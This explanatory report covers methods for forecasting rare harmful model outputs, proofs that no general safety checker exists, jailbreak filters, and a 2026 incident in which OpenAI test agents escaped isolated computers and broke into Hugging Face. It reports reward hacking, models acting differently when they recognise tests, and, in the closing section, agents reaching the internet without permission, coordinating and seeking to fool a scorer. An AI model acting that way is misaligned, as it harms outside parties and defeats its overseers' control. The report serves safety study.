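A higher score means a more dangerous query. For example, a p of 0.000001 gives a score of −2.63, a p of 0.0001 gives −2.22, and a p of 0.5 gives 0.37.

The researchers then take the ten highest scores and note what share of the test queries score at least as high. In a set of 1,000, this is 1 in 1,000 for the highest score, 2 in 1,000 for the next, and so on. They fit a straight line to these ten points:

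ln(1/n) = aQ + b

Here Q is the score that one query in n reaches or exceeds, and a and b are the numbers that make the line fit best. Because ln(1/n) equals −ln n, rearranging the line gives

Q = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

The researchers can now put in a much larger n, find Q, and convert it back into a probability:

p = e^(−e^(−Q))

The formula for Q in the paper has −b instead of +b, which seems to be a mistake because −b does not follow from the line above.

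The following invented example uses two points instead of ten for brevity. Suppose that the worst of 100 queries has a p of 0.000001 and the worst of 1,000 has a p of 0.0001. The line through these points has a = −5.68 and b = −19.52. Each tenfold increase in the number of queries then reduces −ln p by a third.

| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | p for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
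| 100 | 13.8 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1.7% (forecast) |

None of the 1,000 test queries is likely to produce a bad answer when asked once, but the forecast is that 100,000 queries will include one that gives a bad answer about once in 60 attempts. The example also confirms the sign error, because with −b the formula would give a p of 99% for the worst of 1,000 queries, while the measured value is 0.01%. The error is probably only in the printed text, since the team's forecasts were often close.

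The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three standard patterns as the sample grows. In one, called the Gumbel distribution, the scores of the rarest cases lie close to a straight line on this kind of graph. Jones and colleagues give some reasons to expect this pattern in language models but do not prove that it must hold.

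Harm can become likely even when no single query is especially dangerous. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a bad answer, the chance of at least one bad answer is 63%. The team also forecasts this combined risk by simulating a whole deployment with the estimated probabilities.

### How accurate the forecasts were

To check the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for harmful information. They divided these into test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries and larger sets of 10,000 to 90,000 that stood in for real use, then compared each forecast with what the larger set contained. They also compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest.

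The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, while the simpler method's forecast was too low in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they may lead a developer to release a model that needs more work.

The method's average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The average error fell from about a hundredfold with 100 test queries to about twentyfold with 1,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so even a large relative error could be small in absolute terms.

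Jones and colleagues report in their introduction that 86% of forecasts are within a factor of ten. That figure covers only forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, while the 72% covers many combinations of sizes, including test sets of only 100 queries. The 72% is therefore a better guide to how the method performs in general.

For both figures, the researchers mostly calculated the chance of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can give the same information in many different words. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they asked each of 10,000 queries at least 100 times and counted every answer that contained a key piece of information. The average error was about a factor of 1.5. Sometimes a query in the larger set produced such an answer more than half the time, although no test query had. The forecast correctly predicted 75% of these cases. This is more encouraging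 than the main result, but the experiment covered one model and larger sets of at most 10,000 queries, and it required at least a million answers.

The team also tested ordinary use, with no attacker. They generated about 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as medicine and sales, then asked multiple-choice questions about whether the assistant would seek power, resist being switched off or copy itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the worst case were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. But when they averaged over groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well. A model's multiple-choice answers are also only weak evidence of what it would do with real access to a company's computers.

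Even a rough forecast can help testers divide limited time. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who could generate attacks with either a cheap model or an expensive one. Choosing by forecast gave the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always using the model that was more often the better choice. When the options differed by more than a hundredfold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

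### What a forecast assumes

Researchers have to specify a behaviour before they can calculate its elicitation probability, so the method could not have revealed emergent misalignment to anyone who was not already looking for it.

The test queries must also resemble the ones users will send. Jones and colleagues drew both sets from the same source, so they changed the number of queries but not their type. Real attackers change their questions when a model refuses, and users find new uses for a model as it improves. A small trial with real users would help, but it could not show what people will ask a year later.

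The forecast also depends on very few observations. If the worst of the 1,000 queries in the example above had a p of 0.00001 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for 100,000 queries would fall from 1.7% to 0.03%. Using ten points reduces the effect of any single query, but the team still lists this sensitivity as a limitation.

Finally, the trend has to continue beyond the tested range. The simulated deployments were at most about a thousand times larger than the test sets. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, or twice as many powers of ten, and the method's errors tended to grow with distance. The authors nevertheless think that reaching billions of queries requires only slightly more extrapolation. For a developer with 1,000 clean tests, the rule of three gives a weak limit but needs few assumptions. The forecast is much more specific, but it could be badly wrong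 if the trend changes.

### Cheaper and better estimates

Several studies from 2026 address the effort needed to measure small probabilities. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed that checking a single answer per request can miss many harmful outputs. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without special tricks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most probable answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer. After 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% had produced at least one. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

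Generating ten thousand answers per request takes a lot of computation, so the team used *importance sampling*. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They then drew answers from the unsafe version and weighted each harmful one by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

Suppose that the unsafe version gives 200 harmful answers out of 1,000, and that each is 2,000 times less probable under the original model. The estimate for the original model is

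(200 ÷ 1,000) × (1 ÷ 2,000) = 0.0001

Asking the original model 1,000 times would have a 90% chance of producing no harmful answer. In Angell and colleagues' experiments, the technique needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match direct sampling. It requires access to the model's internals, so outside testers could not use it on most commercial systems. It also relies on another model to judge which answers are harmful.

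This work removes a weakness in Jones and colleagues' method, which mostly relied on the probability of one fixed answer. It also shows how much the results depend on the choice of queries. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword the requests, without trying to defeat the safeguards, the chance of a harmful answer often changed by several powers of ten. In one case it rose from about one in a million to 19%, a danger that a developer who tested only the original wording would have missed.

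The team then used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. This was easier than forecasting real use because the second group was only about twice as large as the first, and the random split probably put versions of the same request in both.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes another way to estimate individual probabilities, which could also be used in Jones and colleagues' forecasts. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues warn that events almost impossible to observe in testing will occur noticeably often in public use. In their experiments, they measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, which shows that the mathematics works but does not measure a safety risk.

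Outsiders can use a method from Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, because it needs only a model's answers. It approaches a rare event in stages. The researchers start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, generate similar prompts and repeat. If they keep the top 10% at each of three stages, and 20% of the final prompts cause the failure, the estimated probability is

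0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for extremely long answers, and also checked the ten open models for endless repetition. These failures waste computing power but do little other harm. As few as 200 queries were enough for an estimate. The method builds its prompts from the vocabulary of another language model, and the results varied substantially with the choice of that model. The researchers therefore say their figures are useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but do not estimate how often the failures occur in real use.

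### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI has tried to avoid unrealistic queries by using real ones. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take conversations that users had with an earlier ChatGPT model, remove identifying details and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next answer, and a grading model checks it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real conversations to see whether the forecast was right.

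The researchers analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When the rate of some misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories where the researchers could compare the method with tests built from prompts that had caused trouble before, the method was right 92% of the time and those tests were right 54%.

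For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Overall, they could not show that the method was better than assuming each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. Many rates had hardly changed. Among the 11 that had changed by at least half, replaying conversations gave the better forecast for eight.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a way GPT-5.1 had exploited the reward system in training. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers think the forecast was wrong mainly because their simulation did not match the real software environment closely enough. A better simulation might fix that, but a developer would not know before release which of the 20 forecasts was the bad one.

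The method partly avoids the need to name a failure in advance, because an automated audit also searches the new answers for unfamiliar misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues report that such an audit would have found calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1. They already knew about this failure when they tested the audit, so the result is less convincing than finding a new one would be.

Before the GPT-5.4 results came in, the team predicted that no new kind of misbehaviour would occur at a rate of about 0.003% or more. By the rule of three, 100,000 answers without such a failure would support that limit, but a billion answers could still contain 30,000 failures. Eshra and colleagues also criticise the simulation for losing precision when events become rare enough. Replaying conversations is therefore much more useful for forecasting everyday misbehaviour than for forecasting a catastrophe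 that might need only one failure in a billion.

The evidence also comes from OpenAI, and the main experiments left out business accounts, uploaded files and the company's coding agent. Outsiders can still try a version of the method, because forecasts based on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, were weaker but informative.

### When a model recognises a test

All these calculations assume that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Williams and colleagues warn that models sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently, which can distort risk estimates. This is one possible cause of the evaluation gap.

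A large test can be much less informative if the model recognises that it is being tested. If a model recognises 90% of its tests and never misbehaves in those, a developer who runs 10,000 tests and sees no failures has only 1,000 that provide evidence about ordinary use. The rule of three then gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognised every test, even three billion clean results would provide no evidence about its behaviour in ordinary use. A tail forecast would have the same problem, because the measured elicitation probabilities would be too low.

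Replaying real conversations should make models less likely to recognise a test, since the prompts come from people who were not writing tests. Williams and colleagues found that models treated replayed conversations as tests far less often than they did traditional evaluations, and about as often as they did conversations in real use. This is good evidence that realistic prompts reduce recognition, but weaker evidence of how much recognition had distorted earlier results. Traditional tests also use harder and stranger questions, which could change a model's behaviour even if it did not recognise the test.

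Tests of severe dangers are harder to make realistic. Ordinary ChatGPT conversations rarely give a model a chance to sabotage a project or copy itself to another computer, so testers have to invent those situations. Williams and colleagues still consider such stress tests crucial. Testing an agent also requires files, websites and programs that respond as real ones would, and a wrong detail in any of them could reveal to the agent that it is being tested. The team had some success simulating these tools for OpenAI's internal agents, but reproducing them realistically remains a central difficulty.

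## Proofs that no general safety check exists, and what narrow filters can do

A proof from the 1950s shows that no single program can correctly determine, from the code of every AI system, whether that system will ever do harm. Developers would want such a program because testing can only sample what a model does. Analysing the model itself might tell them more, as an engineer can calculate whether a bridge will hold without driving every possible lorry across it. The proof is short and sound, but people often conclude more from it than it supports.

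### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The *halting problem* is to decide, for any computer program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run forever. Running the program and waiting cannot always settle the question, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that the problem is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly in every case.

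Suppose somebody has written a perfect predictor of whether a program will halt. A programmer can then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and does the opposite of the prediction. It loops forever if the prediction is "halts", and halts if the prediction is "runs forever". The predictor is wrong about this program, so it cannot be perfect.

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. *Rice's theorem* states that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has that property. The theorem does not apply to questions about the code itself, such as its length. It does apply to "never harms anyone", since a program that prints "hello" and stops has this property and a program that wipes hospital records does not.

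Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, spelled out the argument for AI. Imagine a perfect harm-checker, which takes any program and its input and correctly decides whether running them would harm people. Now take a program T whose halting is in question, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run T.
2. Do something that harms people.

T runs in isolation and can't hurt anyone, so the new program does harm only if it reaches step 2, which happens only if T halts. We could therefore use the harm-checker's verdict on the new program to determine whether T halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm-checker cannot exist.

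For example, T might search the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture, stated in 1742 and still unproven, is that no such number exists. The two-step program is harmless if the conjecture is true and harmful if it is false, so a perfect harm-checker would have to settle the conjecture.

Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program on data as complex as the state of the world. They conclude that no single algorithm can contain every such machine. At best, people would have to accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful.

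*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion under more generous assumptions. It supposes that people already have a judge function, a program that correctly classifies any single output as acceptable or not, which removes all disagreement about values. Even then, no verifier can determine for every model whether its outputs will be acceptable for every possible input, because somebody could build a model that runs a copy of the verifier on itself and gives an unacceptable output only if the verifier approves the model.

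### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out a single checker for all programs, but it still allows proofs about particular programs. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge made this objection soon after Alfonseca and colleagues' paper attracted press attention. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of an entirely predictable program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then finishes. It also draws a comparison with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof.

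Alfonseca and colleagues' own example, the busy beaver, supports CSER's point. A busy beaver is a very simple abstract computer that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops, given a fixed number of internal states. No algorithm can identify busy beavers of every size. When the paper appeared, mathematicians did not know the answer even for five states. The best candidate ran for 47,176,870 steps, and mathematicians had been unable to analyze about 40 other machines. In 2024 an online collaboration resolved the remaining machines and proved that the candidate was the busy beaver. The problem could therefore be solved for five states, though it took decades, even though no algorithm can solve it in general. The six-state problem is far harder, since a machine found in 2010 runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

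CSER also thinks that engineers could design even a very capable AI so that it never runs arbitrary programs. Today, that would severely limit coding agents, which are useful because they write and run new programs. A time limit is less restrictive, and anyone can find out whether a program halts within ten minutes by running it for ten minutes. But a time limit only removes the theoretical obstacle. An agent can do a lot in ten minutes, and CSER accepts that complex programs may have unintended consequences that nobody predicts in practice.

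*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's result, and from Kurt Gödel's related theorems about the limits of mathematical proof, that any sufficiently powerful model will behave in ways nobody can predict. This may be true of some of a model's behaviour, but the behaviour that matters can still be predictable. For example, if a model's computer has no network connection, we know the model can't send its text anywhere, even if nobody knows what it will write next.

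The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) lists Rice's theorem among the results that rule out 100% guarantees. In practice, this means a regulator can never be certain about every possible system. The theorem does not address whether a regulator could get a weaker assurance, such as no more than one failure in every billion uses.

*The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that, under general conditions, the impossibility results also apply to systems that are allowed to fail occasionally. This cannot be true of every kind of error rate, because random tests that resemble real use can establish an upper limit on the average rate. The claim is more plausible for the worst case an attacker might find.

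### Checking a single model

An exhaustive check is possible in principle for a model with a limited input. If the input has L bits, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and Melo and colleagues point out that somebody could try them all. For a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and prompts of exactly 100 tokens, the number of prompts is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰

A hundred tokens is a paragraph of roughly 75 words. A computer that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵, a negligible fraction of the possible prompts of that length. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but testers can't safely skip them, because strange text sometimes affects a model in unexpected ways.

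A mathematical proof can cover a whole range of inputs at once, without testing each one. How much work the proof takes depends on the kind of system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) collects several results on the hardest cases of each kind.

| System to verify | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| Networks of simple on-off units | NP-complete | A bad input is easy to confirm, but every known method may take exponentially long to find one |
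| Sufficiently flexible decision rules, with a strict safety requirement | coNP-complete | One bad input proves the rule unsafe, but there may be no short proof that a rule is safe |
| A simplified form of transformer, the design behind language models | EXPSPACE-complete | The memory needed can grow exponentially with the size of the problem |
| Systems that can run any program | Undecidable | No algorithm works in every case |

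The first row is the easiest to explain. In many neural networks, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative number with zero. Once we know which units are passing numbers on, the rest of the calculation is simple arithmetic that a computer can check quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Verification software can rule out many patterns without examining them, and this works well for some small networks. Nobody has found a method that works quickly for every small network, and language models are vastly larger.

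These are worst-case results, as Großmann acknowledges, so they do not show that a particular model is hard to verify. But they mean developers cannot expect faster computers alone to solve the problem. If each extra unit doubles the work, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more units in the same time.

A model also does not stay fixed for long. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) accepts that people can in principle check a single finite system, but argues that no algorithm can check all of them, and that certifying today's version does not show whether the system will still be safe after it next changes itself. The paper is a single-author preprint, but this part of its argument closely follows Rice's theorem. It applies to systems that can change themselves without restriction. A developer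 could allow only changes that have passed a new check, but Gumbau Mezquita thinks this gives up some of the generality that makes such a system attractive.

### Why training seldom makes an output impossible

If nobody can check every prompt, a developer might try to train the model so that it can't produce a harmful answer to any of them. The formula that turns a model's scores into probabilities gets in the way. For each token v that might come next, the model calculates a score s(v). The *softmax* function converts the scores into probabilities:

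P(v) = e^(s(v)/τ) ÷ Σ e^(s(u)/τ)

The sum covers every token u in the vocabulary, and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Because e raised to any power is greater than zero, every token gets a probability above zero, however far training lowers its score.

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, use an example of three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are as follows.

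| Token | Score | Softmax probability | With a 95% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 70.5% | 73.1% |
| b | 2 | 26.0% | 26.9% |
| c | 0 | 3.5% | 0% |

Suppose c begins a harmful answer and training lowers its score from 0 to −10. Its probability falls to about one in 600,000, a big improvement but not zero.

The last column shows a sampling rule called *top-p*. The software keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen total, here 95%. It sets the probabilities of the other tokens to zero and rescales those of the tokens it kept. *Top-k* sampling instead keeps a fixed number of tokens, such as the 50 most probable. Ji and colleagues also describe *sparsemax*, a replacement for softmax that can itself give low-scoring tokens a probability of zero.

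These rules make some outputs impossible, but they remove tokens for being improbable rather than harmful. If a user words a request so that a harmful continuation becomes likely, the rules keep the harmful tokens and may remove the ones needed for a refusal. A developer could instead ban particular words, but the model could still use synonyms, and the ban would stop it from helping a chemistry student or a worried parent who needs the banned words.

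The softmax argument is weaker than it sounds, because it applies to any text, however unlikely. If a harmful answer needs 200 tokens and each has a probability of one in 1,000, the chance of the whole answer is 10⁻⁶⁰⁰, which is negligible. The risk depends on whether a different prompt can make those tokens likely. Großmann cites a mathematical framework by Wolf and colleagues in which a long enough prompt can bring out any behaviour that has a probability above zero. If real models behave like that framework, a small probability under ordinary prompts offers little protection against somebody who chooses the prompt.

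### Safe parts and a harmful whole

Großmann, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, uses these results in a broader case against treating alignment as a problem that researchers can solve once. He argues that human values do not provide a single fixed target, that nobody can guarantee a complex system will meet a target in every situation, and that meeting it would still not make society safe. His title is stronger than his argument, since he accepts that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified goals under restricted conditions. By "not solvable" he means that general guarantees are unavailable.

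His point about society is the most original, because it would hold even if someone overcame the mathematical limits. He thinks systems that are each acceptable alone can do harm together, or through how people and institutions respond to them. In one of his examples, a program sends police to areas with a lot of recorded crime. The police record more crime there because they are present, the program learns from the new records, and it sends more police to the same streets. Ensign and colleagues showed in 2018 that this can spiral even when police record crime accurately wherever they go. Someone who examined the program's decisions only one at a time might find nothing wrong.

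He also cites experiments with groups of AI agents. Shen and colleagues built organisations out of models trained to follow the ethical principles of Anthropic's Claude. The organisations met business goals better than single models did, but their solutions scored worse on ethics. Großmann concedes that none of these studies established that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The studies are good evidence that safety training does not automatically carry over to a group, but much weaker evidence about how individually safe systems behave together.

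*CAGE* (2026) examines mathematically how agents can decide whether an action is safe when their information may be wrong. To illustrate its argument with invented numbers, suppose an agent wants to pay an £88 bill from an account with a £100 limit. The amount might be wrong by up to £8, and the account might be of another type, with a £90 limit.

- If only the amount is wrong, the payment is at most £96, which is below £100.
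- If only the account type is wrong, the payment is £88, which is below £90.
- If both are wrong, the payment may be £96 with a limit of £90.

The payment passes a separate check for each of the two kinds of error, but it is unsafe. With these figures, the same thing happens for any bill above £82 and up to £90. An engineer can prevent this by checking the errors together, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more things can go wrong.

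Großmann concludes that society should invest now in monitoring AI for harm after release and in making institutions more resilient, instead of waiting for a solution that may never arrive. This supports people who want more work on present harms, since monitoring finds harms that are already happening. His conclusion is less convincing for an irreversible catastrophe. He criticises the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants AI development to stop until researchers have solved alignment, but someone at the institute could accept all his arguments and conclude that development should never resume.

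### Building systems that people can check

Melo and colleagues argue from the same theorem that if nobody can verify an arbitrary AI after training, developers should build one from parts they have already proved safe, using only combinations that preserve the proof. For example, a program that estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat can end with a step that replaces any result above 1 with 1 and any below 0 with 0. The output is then always a valid probability, whatever the rest of the program does.

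This appears to contradict Großmann's claim that alignment does not survive when systems are combined. Both can be right because only some properties survive combination. If two programs always halt, running one after the other always halts too. But two shops that each use an AI system to set a reasonable price may end up with unreasonable prices after reacting to each other. A developer using Melo's method has to prove that the property in question survives each combination.

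Combining parts in a loop can break even a simple guarantee. A language model always finishes its answer because the software stops it after a set number of tokens, but an agent that calls the model repeatedly may never finish. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a limited number of steps. They note that this makes verification possible in principle but does not make the agent aligned.

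*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025) also proposes a more ambitious safeguard, in which a judge function examines every output before release and the software replaces any rejected output with a harmless standard reply. With a perfect judge, the combined system is safe by construction. The published version acknowledges that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. One line of code can check that an output is between 0 and 1, but checking that an output will not harm a particular reader would require information about who the reader is and what she will do next.

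Real filters are imperfect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably separate harmful prompts or answers from harmless ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues set out a general design for *guaranteed safe AI* in 2024, and the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro have argued for a similar approach. It has three components: a *world model* that describes how actions affect the surroundings, a *specification* that states precisely what must not happen, and a *verifier* that proves the system will meet the specification, or proves an upper limit on the chance that it will not.

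For a warehouse robot, for example, the specification might forbid the robot from touching a person while moving faster than a slow walk. The world model would contain the robot's braking distance and the maximum speed at which people move. The verifier could then prove that the robot always brakes in time. If a child runs in faster than the world model allows, the proof is still mathematically valid, but it no longer guarantees that the robot will brake in time.

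Großmann generalizes this objection, arguing that any guarantee depends on the specification and the world model. He imagines an AI system that helps a drug company improve how a protein binds. The work may be harmless as far as anyone knows, until somebody discovers a dangerous virus that relies on nearly the same binding. A specification written before the discovery could not have mentioned that virus. This problem is serious for a general assistant but much less so for a robot in a closed building. Engineers already use formal proofs in narrow settings. Alfonseca and colleagues mention train scheduling, and CSER mentions an operating system.

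Certificates can also be correct but often unavailable. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) describes guarantees, backed by computer-checked proofs, for programs built around language models. One certificate concerns how much small edits to a text affect the numbers that represent it inside the program, and it holds whenever a certain condition is met. In tests, long paragraphs met the condition 98–100% of the time, but short queries written to cause trouble met it only 20–30% of the time. The certificate was therefore less available for the kind of input an attacker would be most likely to use. Unlike with an ordinary filter, however, the developer knows when the certificate does not apply.

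Restricting what a system may do requires no new mathematics. If the software around an AI office assistant lets it read a calendar and propose meeting times, but gives it no way to delete files or send money, then a mistake by the model can't cause either. A developer can confirm this without understanding the model, because she has to check only the permission software, which can be small and ordinary enough to analyse. The guarantee doesn't cover what a model says, so it would not stop a chatbot from giving a suicidal teenager bad advice.

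Restrictions also make a system less useful. Alfonseca and colleagues note that the most secure container could leave an AI with no purpose. For example, an assistant that is not allowed to send email cannot reply to a customer's email. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, whom Großmann cites, argue that fixed rules for agents either let through some instructions planted by attackers or block some legitimate requests. The company using the agent has to decide which error it prefers.

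### Filters for one kind of harm

A developer that cannot guarantee good behaviour in general can still focus on one kind of misuse, as Anthropic has done for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its *constitutional classifiers* are filters based on a written list of permitted and forbidden content. A language model uses the list to generate many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and the company trains the filters on these examples. If the company changes the list, it can generate new examples and retrain the filters.

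*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two filters. One examines the user's request, and the other examines the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reads the request and the answer together, since either may look innocent alone. A filter that needs little compute checks every conversation and passes only the suspicious ones to a filter that needs more.

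| | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Protection | Successful attacks in an automated test fell from 86% to 4.4% | In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as an unprotected model's |
| Refusals in ordinary use | 0.38 percentage points more than without the filters | 0.05% of traffic |
| Extra computing | 23.7% | One-fortieth of the cost of a simpler design that also reads request and answer together |

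The rows are not exactly comparable, because the teams measured different things. They still suggest that, within a year, protection came to use much less computing and annoy users much less. In a million ordinary conversations, an extra 0.38% is 3,800 refusals, while 0.05% is 500. Some of those refusals may be justified, but most people who ask about chemistry or disease have good reasons.

The protection is strong but incomplete. In the automated test, 4.4% of the 10,000 attacks, or 440, still succeeded. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that safety researchers must show what a system cannot be made to do, and that the 0.1% of cases a model fails are more informative than a score of 99.9%. By that standard, the 440 successful attacks deserve more attention than the 9,560 that failed. In a public trial of the 2025 system, four people got through all eight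 levels. Under the 2026 criterion, an attack that obtained seven detailed answers out of eight would not count against the system, although one answer might be enough to help someone build a weapon.

Anthropic ran or organised these tests itself and has a commercial interest in good results. But it invited outsiders to attack the system and paid for successful attacks, and their attempts are better evidence than tests by its own staff alone. The tests cannot show how the filters would perform against a government laboratory with years to work on an attack.

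Filters are unusually well suited to the subject of weapons. Experts can write down much of what is dangerous, few members of the public need detailed instructions, and the possible harm is so great that several hundred wrongful refusals in a million seem acceptable. A filter can also recognise the danger within a single conversation.

Many present harms lack that last feature. When a model rates a job applicant too low because of her name, the answer may look reasonable. The bias becomes visible only when somebody compares many applicants, so a filter that checks one conversation at a time will miss it. Flattery is similar, because a hundred encouraging replies in a row may feed a delusion even though a single one is harmless. Sexualised pictures of real people are easier to filter. A filter can often detect a request to undress the person in a photograph, even if it cannot determine whether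 that person has agreed.

Filtering more subjects leads to more wrongful refusals and more computing. If ten filters each wrongly refused a different 0.05% of conversations, together they would refuse 0.5%, or 5,000 in a million. At the 2025 rate of 0.38% each, they would refuse 38,000. If each filter added 23.7% to the computing bill, ten would more than triple it. A single filter trained on all ten subjects would probably be cheaper, but it would have to distinguish harmful from legitimate requests in each subject, which is much harder for some subjects than for weapons.

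Expert labour is harder to share, because each subject needs its own experts, test questions and decision about how many innocent users the company is willing to turn away. The 1,700 hours of attacks on the 2026 system equal about a year's full-time work for one person, not including the work of writing the list, building the filters and studying the results.

A company therefore gets strong protection one subject at a time, and its choice of the next subject also determines whom it protects first. Europe's code of practice influences that choice. Its compulsory list includes weapons but not intimate images, so a signatory with the staff for only one new filter has a regulatory reason to choose weapons.

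## The 2026 tests that harmed outsiders

To measure how much a model could help a hacker, developers switch off the filters that hide part of what it can do and let it attack practice targets on isolated computers. OpenAI was running such a test in July 2026 when its agents escaped from those computers and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI meant the test to measure a future risk, but it harmed a company that had no part in it.

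### How the agents reached Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to exploit a particular weakness in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the test on two models. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer safeguards than the public version. The other, which did most of the damage, was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The company never intended to release it.

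OpenAI published its account, the *OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, on 26 August. Three outside researchers published their findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They analysed more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other, and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

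OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. About 1,200 exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and roughly 700 joined the attack. Agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. They ran their own programs on 41 of the units that process datasets for its website, copied four private collections of code and gained administrator control of part of its computing system.

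Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face said the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed to be connected with cyber tests, and it reported no effect on the other models and datasets on its site. The agents also used someone's account on a second company's service and broke into a customer's application on a third company's service. The damage was limited, although the agents probably had enough control to do much more.

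The two reports differ on why hundreds of agents attacked a company. OpenAI writes that the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that they mainly wanted to know how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents could already produce correct final answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them, and they wanted to learn how to fool that check. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

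### Six weeks of warnings

The agents had been misusing the shared service since May, as OpenAI's report records.

| Date | What agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Left each other messages and reached the internet without permission | An internal team noticed some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed the research network | Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and decided not to stop the test |
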